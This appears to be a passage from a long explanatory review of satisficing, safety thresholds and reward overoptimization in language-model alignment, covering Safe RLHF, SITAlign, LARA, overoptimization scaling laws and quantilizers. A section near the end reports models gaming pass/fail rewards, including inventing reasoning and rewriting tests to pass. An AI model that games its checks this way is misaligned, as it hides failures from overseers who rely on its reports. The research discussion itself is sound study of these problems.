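Many products already collect such labels through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but Lambert reports that developers make little use of alternatives to pairwise comparisons.

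### Standards that rise

A label of "good" or "bad" depends on the person's threshold when they gave it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 to measure how such thresholds change. Voters could choose either answer, declare a tie or say that both were bad. The study covered only models that did not change, so improvements to the models could not affect the results.

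For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. It started low, so the overall average was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that people judged often in both years. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher on their first vote than earlier ones. Harder prompts and changes to the website didn't explain the trend. Yet in 2024, among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed at about two-thirds.

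This fits Simon's idea that aspiration levels rise when good options are easy to find. It also means that a developer who combines acceptability labels from different years is mixing different standards. Chen and colleagues recommend keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation to measure the drift. Correcting for changes estimated from other pairs of models reduced the trend for any given model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19 on average.

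Many voters probably also had a preference between two acceptable answers or two unacceptable ones. If they cared only whether an answer passed their threshold, they would pick a winner only when exactly one answer passed. For two equally strong models that pass or fail independently, this happens at most half the time, and less often if both tend to fail on hard prompts. Voters picked a winner 64% of the time, even though they could have declared a tie. Some may have clicked at random, and some pairs matched models of unequal strength, which could explain part of the difference.

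Draws are hard to interpret too. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang et al., 2025) found that draws were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, but that the closeness of the two models' ratings made almost no difference. A voter may declare a draw on an easy question because both answers pass their threshold, or because both answers are the same.

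Chen and colleagues suggest asking people, for every comparison, which answer is better and whether each is acceptable. If people who accept both the 9 and the 7 still reliably choose the 9, they still care about quality above the threshold. An even split would be harder to interpret, because they might not have read both recipes carefully. Closer reading could also explain the rise in "both are bad" votes, since a voter who notices more mistakes will reject more answers even if she hasn't raised her standards. Chen and colleagues propose testing this with answers that contain known flaws.

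## How are thresholds built into the training and use of language models?

Even with good data on what people find acceptable, a developer still has to make a language model respect the threshold. Usually the two goals are to help the user and to avoid harm. The developer can train a separate reward model for each goal and add up the weighted scores, or make responses as helpful as possible while keeping harm within a limit.

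Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a limit. As Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, explain, it learns a reward from people's judgements of helpfulness and a separate cost from their judgements of harm. It then trains the language model to solve this problem:

maximize: average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

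subject to: average cost ≤ limit

The first line is the ordinary RLHF objective. The second line limits the average cost over all prompts and responses. If each harmless response has a cost of −1, each harmful one has a cost of 5, and the limit is 0, the model could give a harmful response to one prompt in six and stay within the limit.

### Applying a threshold while the model writes

Changing the limit in Safe RLHF means training the model again. In *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues (2025) propose SITAlign, which steers the model as it writes, without retraining it, so a developer can change the threshold at any time. They base it on Simon's work, which they take to mean that people maximize a main goal while making sure their other goals reach acceptable levels.

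A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it gives each possible next token a probability. At every step, SITAlign looks for new probabilities that solve the following problem:

maximize: expected helpfulness − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

subject to: expected harmlessness ≥ threshold

"Expected" refers to the score that the finished response will get on average. There can be several thresholds, and the main goal can be something other than helpfulness. The procedure for each token is:

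1. Draw ten candidate tokens from the starting model.
2. Estimate the value of each candidate on every goal. To do this, let an already trained model finish the response from that token, and score the result with the reward models.
3. Calculate a multiplier, λ, for each threshold. It is zero if the candidates already meet the threshold on average, and positive if they fall short.
4. Give each candidate a new probability proportional to its old probability × e^((helpfulness + λ × harmlessness) / β).
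5. Draw the next token using the new probabilities, add it to the response and start again.

Simon's satisficer saves effort by stopping early, but SITAlign requires a lot of extra computation. A 300-token response involves 3,000 candidates, each of which needs at least one trial continuation. SITAlign also sets no threshold for its main goal. It is closest to the renter who views all five flats and takes the best one within his limits.

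Finding the exact value of λ would take repeated calculation at every token. Chehade and colleagues instead use a quadratic approximation, which replaces the curve they need to minimize with a parabola whose lowest point has a simple formula. With a single threshold and β at 1, and leaving helpfulness aside, the published formula reduces to:

λ = (threshold − average harmlessness) / (average of harmlessness squared)

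The formula's λ can be far from the value needed to meet the threshold. Suppose two equally likely tokens have expected harmlessness of −16 and −10, and the threshold is −12. The average is −13, so the method has to shift some probability towards the safer token. The formula gives a λ of about 0.006, which raises the average only to −12.95. Reaching −12 would take a λ of about 0.116, about twenty times as large.

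The result also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 13 points to both scores and to the threshold leaves the problem unchanged, but the formula then gives a λ of 0.111, which is nearly right. The error arises because the method approximates a quantity, while the exact problem contains that quantity's logarithm. The paper's theoretical bounds don't rule out such misses, because they limit the loss on a combined measure of the main goal and the thresholds, not the shortfall on any one threshold. In practice, a developer would have to adjust the threshold by trial and error until the responses are as intended.

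### Does SITAlign work?

Chehade and colleagues first ran a pilot to check that harmlessness needs only to be good enough. They took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset for safety research, and generated 20 responses with Zephyr-7B-β, an open model. A reward model scored the responses for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0. The researchers divided the scale into six equal bands and asked GPT-4 which responses in each band were harmless. The share judged harmless rose with the score and was over 90% among responses that scored −12 or more. They concluded that a system can aim for −12 instead of the highest possible score.

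The pilot is useful for choosing a threshold but is weak evidence of what people want. GPT-4 gave yes-or-no verdicts, and the share of "yes" verdicts has to level off as it nears 100%, even if people would still prefer a very safe response to one that only just passes. GPT-4 also judged up to a tenth of the responses above the threshold to be harmful. The share may be higher with SITAlign, because maximizing helpfulness pushes responses down towards the threshold wherever helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, and responses just above −12 are probably less safe than those well above it.

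The main tests covered three pairs of goals.

| Dataset | Starting model | Goal to maximize | Goal with a threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Zephyr-7B-β | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| Anthropic-HH | MPT-7B-Chat | Helpfulness | Humour |
| Summarize-from-Feedback | Minotaur-7B | Summary quality | Faithfulness |

GPT-4 compared each response with one from the starting model and scored both from 1 to 10. The win-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the new response scored at least as high. The main baseline was multi-objective decoding, which also steers a model as it generates text but maximizes a weighted combination of the goals.

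SITAlign did better than multi-objective decoding on the main goal in all three tests. Its win-tie rate for helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF was higher by 22.3% (presumably percentage points), and in the test with humour it was higher by about 10%. But multi-objective decoding scored higher on the goals that had thresholds.

The two methods therefore balanced the goals differently. A developer could also make multi-objective decoding more helpful by putting less weight on harmlessness. To show that thresholds work better than weights, the researchers would have to compare the two methods' helpfulness at the same level of harmlessness. Their results do show that a system can gain helpfulness if it stops pursuing harmlessness beyond a set level, as one would expect when the two goals conflict.

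In one example of this extra helpfulness from the SITAlign paper, a user asked what tools are needed to dismember a body. Multi-objective decoding produced a flat refusal. SITAlign also refused, but suggested that anyone with a lawful reason to ask about human remains consult a funeral director.

The thresholds were not demanding. Chehade and colleagues set them so that responses reached a 50% win-tie rate on the second goal. When that goal was harmlessness, only half the responses had to be at least as harmless as those of the starting model, which had been trained for helpfulness. This standard is relative, so meeting it doesn't show that the responses were acceptable. It may be reasonable for humour, but a reader who relies on a summary would hardly accept that level of faithfulness.

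Raising the threshold made responses more harmless and less helpful, until harmlessness stopped improving. The researchers see this as a sign that setting a threshold is enough. Another possible explanation is that choosing among only ten candidate tokens limits how much the responses can improve. No people judged the responses, and all three starting models were far smaller than today's leading systems.

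### One harmful response in nine

SITAlign and Safe RLHF both set their thresholds on averages, so they can allow responses that a threshold on each response would rule out. Suppose a user asks how to clear a blocked drain, and a model can give three responses.

| Advice | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pour in concentrated acid | 10 | −20 |
| Use caustic soda, with safety steps | 7 | −11 |
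| Call a plumber | 2 | −3 |

The threshold for harmlessness is −12. If it applies to each response, the model can't recommend acid. It recommends caustic soda instead, because that is more helpful than recommending a plumber.

If the threshold applies to the average, the model can do better on helpfulness by varying its advice. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is to recommend acid one time in nine and caustic soda the other eight times:

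average harmlessness = (1 × −20 + 8 × −11) / 9 = −12

average helpfulness = (1 × 10 + 8 × 7) / 9 = 7.33

Recommending only caustic soda scores 7 for helpfulness and exceeds the safety threshold by one point. When the threshold applies only to average safety, the model also recommends acid to some users, which lowers the average to the threshold. Out of 900 users who ask, 100 get this dangerous advice.

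The penalty can make this worse. If all three responses are equally likely under the starting model and β is 1, the best policy recommends acid 24% of the time, caustic soda 62% and a plumber 14%. The penalty keeps some probability on recommending a plumber, and that response's high harmlessness score raises the average, so the policy can recommend acid more often and still meet the threshold.

SITAlign averages over the candidate tokens and over the ways each might continue. If half the responses that begin with a certain word score −20 and the other half score −3, the word has an expected harmlessness of −11.5 and passes. The method checks again at every token. Once a response starts heading towards acid, its expected harmlessness falls and λ rises, which pushes the response back towards safer advice. But this works only if the ten candidates still include safer continuations, and after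 the words "the fastest way is to pour in", they may not.

Whether meeting a threshold on average is good enough depends on the goal. A user who wants an assistant with some humour won't mind an occasional dull reply. But if a reply leads a user to burn their hands with acid, safer advice to other users, such as calling a plumber, doesn't make up for the injury.

A developer who wants each response to meet the threshold can have the model write several complete drafts, discard those below the threshold and return the most helpful of the rest. Rho and Lee's batches of film reviews worked in a similar way. The developer also has to decide what happens if no draft passes. If each draft has a 30% chance of passing, all eight drafts in a batch will fail about 6% of the time. The check relies on the reward model's score, so a harmful response that the reward model wrongly scores above the threshold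 can still be returned.

### The multiplier is a weight

SITAlign's formula for the new probabilities contains a weighted sum, helpfulness + λ × harmlessness. In the drain example without the penalty, λ is 1/3, and the totals are:

acid: 10 − 20/3 = 3.33

caustic soda: 7 − 11/3 = 3.33

plumber: 2 − 3/3 = 1

Acid and caustic soda have equal totals, so the model can mix them. If a developer simply chose a weight of 0.5, the totals would be 0, 1.5 and 0.5, and caustic soda would have the highest.

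So the contrast between thresholds and weighted sums is smaller than Chehade and colleagues suggest when they call their approach a significant departure. The threshold adds a way to set the weight separately in each case, so the developer doesn't have to find one weight that suits every request. Suppose another user asks how to remove a stain. One response scores 10 for helpfulness and −10 for harmlessness, and another scores 8 and −1. Both pass the threshold of −12, so λ is zero and the more helpful response has the advantage. A fixed weight of 1/3 would give them totals of 6.67 and 7.67, and the user would get the less helpful response for the sake of safety beyond what the threshold requires.

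Adapting the weight doesn't remove the problem that kept the school from choosing Clover, because no weighted sum selects a balanced option that falls below a blend of more extreme ones. If caustic soda scored 5 for helpfulness instead of 7, no value of λ would select it. The best policy under the average threshold, again without the penalty, would recommend acid nine times out of 17 and a plumber the other eight. More than half of users would then get the dangerous advice, whereas a threshold on each response would still select caustic soda.

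### One price for every prompt

Chittepu and colleagues use a simpler method, Lagrangian Reward Augmentation or LARA, which sets a single λ for all prompts. It starts from the same problem as Safe RLHF but, like SITAlign, leaves the model unchanged. Each response gets the score:

score = reward − λ × cost

They call λ a "shadow price for harmfulness" because it is the amount of helpfulness that one unit of harm must bring to be worth it. To find the right λ, a developer collects a small set of prompts and has the model write several responses to each. For any λ, the developer can then estimate what the average harm would be if the model favoured high-scoring responses to the extent that β allows. Raising λ never raises this average, so the developer can use a binary search, trying a higher λ if the average is over the limit and a lower one if it is under.

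If the drain example is the only prompt and β is still 1, a λ of 0.5 gives an average harmlessness of −10.4, which is safer than the threshold requires. A λ of 0.25 gives −16.9, which is too harmful. Further steps between these values narrow λ to about 0.44.

The score can then replace the ordinary reward in existing methods such as best-of-N, in which a model writes N responses and the system returns the one with the highest score. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, LARA improved the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Best-of-N did better than methods that steer a model token by token, and came close to methods that retrain it. The link between λ and the limit on average cost is also more reliable for complete responses. For single tokens it is only a rule of thumb, because an exact calculation would have to cover every way the response might continue.

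Once the developer has found λ, LARA no longer uses the threshold and ranks responses by a weighted sum with fixed weights. It can therefore choose a response that fails the threshold when another would pass. If one response scores 10 for helpfulness and −14 for harmlessness, and another scores 5 and −11, a λ of 0.44 gives totals of 3.84 and 0.16, so LARA returns the first, less harmless response. Chittepu and colleagues call their constraint soft and warn that λ may be wrong if real prompts differ from those used to set it. A λ that suits questions about cooking could be much too low for questions about medication.

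Other successors to Safe RLHF change the constraint. Chittepu and colleagues say that HC-RLHF (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability. RAD (2026) compares whole distributions of cost instead of averages. This matters in the drain example, because a policy that recommends acid one time in nine can have an acceptable average cost but a much worse worst case than one that always recommends caustic soda. Both methods retrain the model to meet the standard, so changing the standard later requires retraining it again.

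### Putting harmlessness first

A developer can also avoid weights by ranking the goals. However, the most harmless response to many questions contains nothing useful, and a strict lexicographic rule that puts harmlessness first would select it. The model would tell everyone with a blocked drain to call a plumber, for example, because that response has the best available harmlessness score, −3.

*SPA* (2025) starts from this ordering, with harmlessness as the main goal and helpfulness as the secondary one. It notes that fully optimizing harmlessness before turning to helpfulness isn't feasible for a language model, so it builds pairs of better and worse outputs that reflect the priority and trains the model to favour the better ones.

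*MidPO* (2025) distinguishes online training methods, in which the model writes responses during training, from offline methods, which use a fixed set of comparisons between responses. Safe RLHF is an online method. Offline methods are simpler to run, and they let a developer build a threshold directly into the comparisons.

A baseline in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) builds a harmlessness threshold into its training data, using a dataset in which every response is labeled as harmless or harmful. If both responses in a pair are harmless, the more helpful one wins. Otherwise, the more harmless one wins. The language model then trains on these winners and losers with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

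If the acid response is labelled "harmful" and the other two "harmless", caustic soda beats both acid and the plumber, and the plumber beats acid. The plumber response is safer than caustic soda, but this doesn't count in its favour because both are safe enough. Of the training methods described here, this one treats harmlessness most like a satisficer would, because it applies a cut-off to each response and needs neither an average nor a λ.

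The cut-off applies only to the training data, though. DPO makes acid less likely relative to the other responses but doesn't limit how often the trained model may recommend it. The labels also don't record how close a response was to the cut-off. If caustic soda barely qualified as "harmless", the training data rank it above the plumber just as they would if it were perfectly safe.

### Limits that come before the task

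Some AI companies also publish rules for how their models should behave, and these can put limits ahead of finishing a task. On 14 September 2026, Microsoft released a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the company's own MAI models. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that the draft contains red lines that neither users nor the businesses deploying a model can override. A model must not help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, use deception to escape human oversight, or resist correction or shutdown by authorized people. It must stay within the bounds that operators set and may not expand its own goals. Any AI systems it delegates work to must follow limits at least as strict.

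According to Gibson, the draft also puts predictable safety and control ahead of all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy. For example, it bans exploit code, so a model would have to decline a request for it, however useful the code might be to the user.

A rule like this differs from a threshold on an average, because a model that assists with one cyberattack in nine has broken it. It also differs from a weight, because no amount of helpfulness makes up for breaking the rule. The closest match among decision methods is a conjunctive rule, under which the school hires nobody if no company passes every cut-off. Simon's satisficer would then lower its aspiration level, but relaxing a red line whenever a task proved difficult would defeat its purpose.

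Microsoft plans to revise the draft after a six-week public consultation and use it to guide development from 2027. To train models to follow the rules, developers will again have to choose whether to express "does not assist a cyberattack" through labels, scores or tests. Any method that controls only average behavior can still allow individual violations.

The red lines also don't define when a task is done well enough. A model could obey all of them and still maximize its helpfulness score, as SITAlign does. Chehade and colleagues leave open whether thresholds on the other goals would reduce overoptimization.

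## Does settling for good enough prevent exploitation of a flawed reward?

Thresholds might reduce overoptimization because a reward model can score ordinary answers fairly accurately and still give its highest scores to a few bad ones. A system that searches for the highest score will find those bad answers, while one that accepts the first answer above a threshold will usually end up with an ordinary one.

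### Three answers and a flawed score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. The proxy reward is a weighted average, with weights of 0.6 on the probability that the answer is acceptable and 0.4 on a feature users don't care about. The feature could be an apology. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

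| Answer | Share of the starting model's answers | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Proxy reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Apology | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The proxy ranks the good answer above the mediocre one, and the starting model gives one of those two 98% of the time. A developer who tested the reward model on ordinary output would find it useful. But the proxy gives the apology the highest score, so a pure maximizer always apologizes.

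A satisficer could instead draw answers from the starting model until one scores above 0.6, which takes about two draws on average. The table compares this with picking the highest-scoring of several answers.

| Method | Good | Mediocre | Apology | Average acceptability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model alone | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| First answer above 0.6 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0.88 |
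| Best of 4 answers | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.84 |
| Best of 100 answers | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.47 |
| Highest possible score | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Maximizing with a KL penalty produces a similar rise and fall. As β shrinks, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 at a β of 0.035, then falls to 0.55 at 0.005 and approaches 0.4. Even the best β does slightly worse than the threshold, because the penalized maximizer makes apologies more likely relative to good answers. The threshold accepts both and keeps the starting model's ratio of 49 to 2.

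### How quality rises and then falls

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they treated the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used most of those labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

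The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Under the best-of-N formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

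Random error alone would not explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution, then:

expected true gain = proxy gain × variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

When the true reward and the proxy's error have equal variances, each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average, half a point of true reward. The highest-scoring answer is therefore still the best choice, and settling for a lower-scoring one would only reduce performance. Satisficing helps against a different kind of error, which is worst at the highest scores.

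*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that reward models have errors of this kind. When two answers contained only tokens that the proxy's training data made plausible in that position, the proxy agreed with a gold model about which answer was better 76% of the time. For answers with other tokens, agreement fell to 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The language model wrote more of these unfamiliar answers as training continued.

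A reward model can pass every test on existing data and still fail in use, because optimization changes which answers it has to judge. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls its errors "decision-dependent" for this reason. Doing without a separate reward model doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality.

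### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better results and less overoptimization, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. They assume that the true rewards of different answers are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest KL divergence allowed, and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, then:

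true gain ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data determine the limit, and further optimization can't raise it. The limit grows very slowly with the number of comparisons. With p = 1, it is about 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they tried values of N up to 8,192 to find the one at which best-of-N gave the highest gold score. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gain of the smallest proxies followed the square root of ln M with an R² of 0.99, compared with 0.57 for a straight line in M. The pattern held when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

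Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate the largest gain in reward that a KL penalty allows:

largest gain = β × (KL divergence of trained from starting model + KL divergence of starting from trained model)

A developer can estimate this limit before training, usually from fewer than a thousand answers per prompt. In tests on summarization and safety, best-of-N came close to the limit, while two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short.

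The limit assumes that the reward is correct. Under a KL penalty, an error in the score has the same effect as a real difference, so overrating an answer multiplies its odds by e^(error / β). An error of half a point raises the odds by a factor of 1.6 when β is 1, but by a factor of 148 when β is 0.1. A weaker penalty therefore lets the model pursue higher scores but also magnifies the effect of each scoring error.

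Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging several reward models reduces the damage, and that the expected loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models. But the proof requires the models' errors to cancel out on average. Averaging won't correct an error that every model shares, such as overrating apologies.

### Ways of stopping short

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried the most direct remedy: finding the point where a reward stops being useful and holding it there. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. In place of human ratings, they averaged other measures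 of text quality and diversity.

Quality rose and then fell as either reward increased. The researchers called the turning point the "proxy point" and found that it moved when they considered both rewards together. They then compared several ways of using the proxy points as targets.

| Design | What training aims for |
| --- | --- |
| Exact target | Stay close to the starting model, with each reward at its target |
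| Floor | Stay close to the starting model, with each reward at or above its target |
| Cap | Maximize both rewards, with neither above its target |
| Penalty for missing | Make the squared distance from each target small |

The exact target gave the best final quality, with the floor slightly behind, and both beat ordinary RLHF. The cap did less well, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. Once the reward is high enough, the two successful designs optimize for keeping the model close to where it started. SITAlign has no threshold for its main goal, so that reward can still be overoptimized.

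Dai and colleagues later tested a version of the constrained method with larger models. Their starting model had 7 billion parameters, the gold model 8 billion and the proxies up to 2.7 billion. The constraint kept the proxy reward near its threshold, but the gold reward continued to change. This can happen because very different behaviours can have the same average proxy reward. In the three-answer example, a model that always gives the good answer has an average proxy reward of 0.62 and an acceptability of 0.9. A model that apologizes seven times out of eight and otherwise gives the mediocre answer also averages 0.62, but has an acceptability of only 0.425.

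A reward that flattens out applies to each answer separately, so it avoids this problem with averages. Suppose a developer caps the proxy reward at 0.6. The good answer and the apology then both score 0.6, so a pure maximizer has no reason to prefer either and could still apologize every time. Adding a very small KL penalty would make it give 49 good answers for every 2 apologies, the starting model's ratio. Its acceptability would then be 0.88, the same as that of the satisficer who draws until an answer passes.

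Moskovitz and colleagues' penalty for missing the target resembles a flattened reward, but it also punishes exceeding the target. It did worse than the exact-target and floor methods. One difficulty is that the developer still has to choose each reward's weight, whereas the constrained methods adjust the weights during training.

Early stopping needs no new objective. Developers can collect fresh human ratings during training and stop when the ratings decline, but this is expensive, and when there are several rewards, each may stop being useful at a different time. With best-of-N, stopping early means choosing a smaller N. Rho and Lee's smaller batches of film reviews are a recent example, but they also made the cut-off stricter, so their test doesn't show how much the batch size contributed.

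A stronger KL penalty may have the same effect as early stopping. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty only made it stop sooner. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Dai and colleagues found that even with a penalty, the gold score rose reliably only while the model stayed near its starting point.

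### When cheating is good enough

All these methods assume that an answer with a moderately high score is probably a good one. Pass/fail rewards show how this assumption can be wrong. Developers often train models on programming tasks by running tests on the code, and on mathematics by checking the final answer. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, so a pass is the highest score a model can get. Simon proposed the same two-valued payoff in 1955.

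Models exploit these rewards anyway. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, explains that a checker that evaluates only the result gives the same score to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. A model that can edit files may even rewrite the tests. Because all of these pass, the reward does not favor the honest solution during training.

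Whether a satisficer cheats depends on how common cheating is compared with honest success. Suppose a model solves an easy task honestly in half its attempts and passes by cheating in one attempt out of a hundred. If it keeps trying until it passes, about 2% of its passes will be cheats. On a hard task, it might succeed honestly only once in a thousand attempts and still cheat once in a hundred. About 91% of its passes will then be cheats, even though it stops at the first pass instead of searching for a higher score.

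Raising the standard can therefore make cheating more likely if honest work rarely meets the higher standard and cheating still does. Repeated training makes this worse when developers reward every pass equally and cheating is easier than solving the problem. Each round increases the share of attempts in which the model cheats, and the next round starts from that higher share.

### Finding the right level

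In the three-answer example, any cut-off from 0.48 up to just below 0.62 gives an acceptability of 0.88. At 0.63, only the apology passes, so the satisficer would keep drawing until it got one, which would take about 50 draws on average, and would do no better than the maximizer. A cut-off of 0.4 accepts every answer, so it gives no improvement.

Moskovitz and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in practice. Quality leveled off early when targets were 10% too low, and overoptimization returned when they were 10% too high. They first used several complete training runs to find the right targets, and later a search procedure that adjusted the targets within a single run. Both methods needed some access to the true measure of quality, which the proxy is supposed to replace.

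Aouad and colleagues propose setting the limit according to the amount of data. Under their theory, the KL budget should grow in line with ln(pM), so a developer who doubles the number of comparisons can roughly double N. This helps more with adjusting a limit that already works than with choosing the first one. With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1, their upper bound stops rising at a KL divergence of about 13.3, while the gain they prove achievable stops rising at about 6.7. For best-of-N, these values correspond to choosing from about 1.6 million answers and about 2,100 answers, respectively. The developer also has to estimate p, and human preferences may not follow a normal distribution.

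Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance how far a proxy can be optimized before it fails. Without a mathematical description of how the proxy differs from the goal, developers can't distinguish a harmless difference from one that leads to failure under strong optimization. The paper concludes that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization, since continued optimization could lead to an irreversible loss of control. But if developers don't know when the proxy will fail, they can't be sure that any particular limit is low enough.

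How serious this is depends on whether the damage from going too far can be undone. A company can find the best point to stop training a chatbot by going slightly past it, noticing that the answers have become worse, and returning to an earlier version. If going too far even once could do permanent damage, that approach is unsafe, and a developer has to choose a cautious limit and accept weaker performance.

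### What a limit gives up

A limit also has a drawback when the reward model is right. Suppose the rare answer in the example were unusually good instead of an apology, with an acceptability of 0.95 and still the highest score. The maximizer would get 0.95, and the satisficer with a cut-off of 0.6 would get 0.90. The satisficer gives up 0.05 here to avoid a much larger loss when the top score is wrong, so the choice between them depends on how often the top score is wrong.

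Dai and colleagues tried to avoid this drawback by limiting which answers the model searches instead of how high it scores. Their method uses the reward model's training data to estimate which tokens are plausible at each point in an answer. It gives all other tokens the lowest possible value and then maximizes the reward as usual. With all three sizes of proxy, the method achieved a higher gold reward than ordinary PPO, a KL penalty, the constrained method and two ways of combining several reward models.

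The method maximizes reward while staying close to the training data, and it relies on the reward model being accurate there. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't correct preferences the reward model learned wrongly. If apologies were common in the training data and the reward model had learned to overrate them, the method would treat them as familiar and maximize them too.

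## How does a quantilizer limit optimization, and what does it guarantee?

A developer who can't tell where a proxy reward will fail can still limit how far a system departs from behaviour that people already trust. Jessica Taylor proposed a way to do this, called a quantilizer, in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which is a set of actions weighted by how likely a trusted source, such as a human, is to take them. It ranks the actions by the proxy reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution.

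MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Taylor's work, presents quantilization as a formal version of satisficing. For example, the satisficer that drew answers until one scored above 0.6 was a quantilizer with q = 0.51, because 51% of the starting model's answers scored above 0.6. A satisficer sets a minimum score, while a quantilizer sets the fraction of top-scoring options it will choose from. A quantilizer must also draw at random from the base distribution, but a satisficer may use any search method and take the first acceptable option it finds.

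### A charity's fundraising plans

Suppose a charity asks an AI system to plan its next fundraiser. The base distribution covers the plans its staff might come up with, and the proxy reward is the money raised. One plan in a thousand is to send donors false invoices. This plan raises the most money, but the proxy leaves out the fines and lost trust it would cause. All amounts are in thousands of euros.

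| Plan | Share of the staff's plans | Money raised | Hidden cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False invoices | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Gala dinner | 9.9% | 20 | 0 |
| Cake sale | 90% | 2 | 0 |

A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the top 10% of plans. In that group, 1% of the plans are false invoices and the rest are gala dinners, so the quantilizer sends false invoices 1% of the time. The next table compares several values of q. At q = 1, the quantilizer imitates the staff.

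| Method | Chance of false invoices | Average money raised | Average hidden cost | Money minus cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating the staff | 0.1% | 3.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 0.2% | 5.8 | 2 | 3.8 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1% | 20.8 | 10 | 10.8 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 10% | 28 | 100 | −72 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The best setting here is q = 0.1, but the charity can't see the last two columns, only that the money keeps rising as q falls. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 paper on the theory of AI agents, compares q to a knob that seems to improve performance as one turns it, while the risk grows until the system fails, perhaps suddenly.

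### Why the hidden cost can rise only so far

Taylor's main theorem limits the damage without requiring anyone to know what the hidden cost is. Let p(a) be the probability of an action a under the base distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of q under the base. To turn them into a complete distribution, the quantilizer divides each of their probabilities by q, and it gives every other action a probability of zero. An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever is left over, which is never more than p(a)/q. So for every action:

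Q(a) ≤ p(a) / q

A 0.1-quantilizer therefore never makes an action more than ten times as likely as it was. Multiplying both sides by the action's cost and adding up over all actions gives a limit on the expected cost:

sum of Q(a) × cost(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of p(a) × cost(a)

The sum on the right is the expected cost of the base distribution. With q at 0.1, the expected hidden cost is at most 10 times what it would be if the staff chose for themselves, and with q at 0.01 it is at most 100 times. In the example, the quantilizer raises the expected hidden cost from 1 to exactly 10, while the maximizer, which has no such limit, raises it to 1,000.

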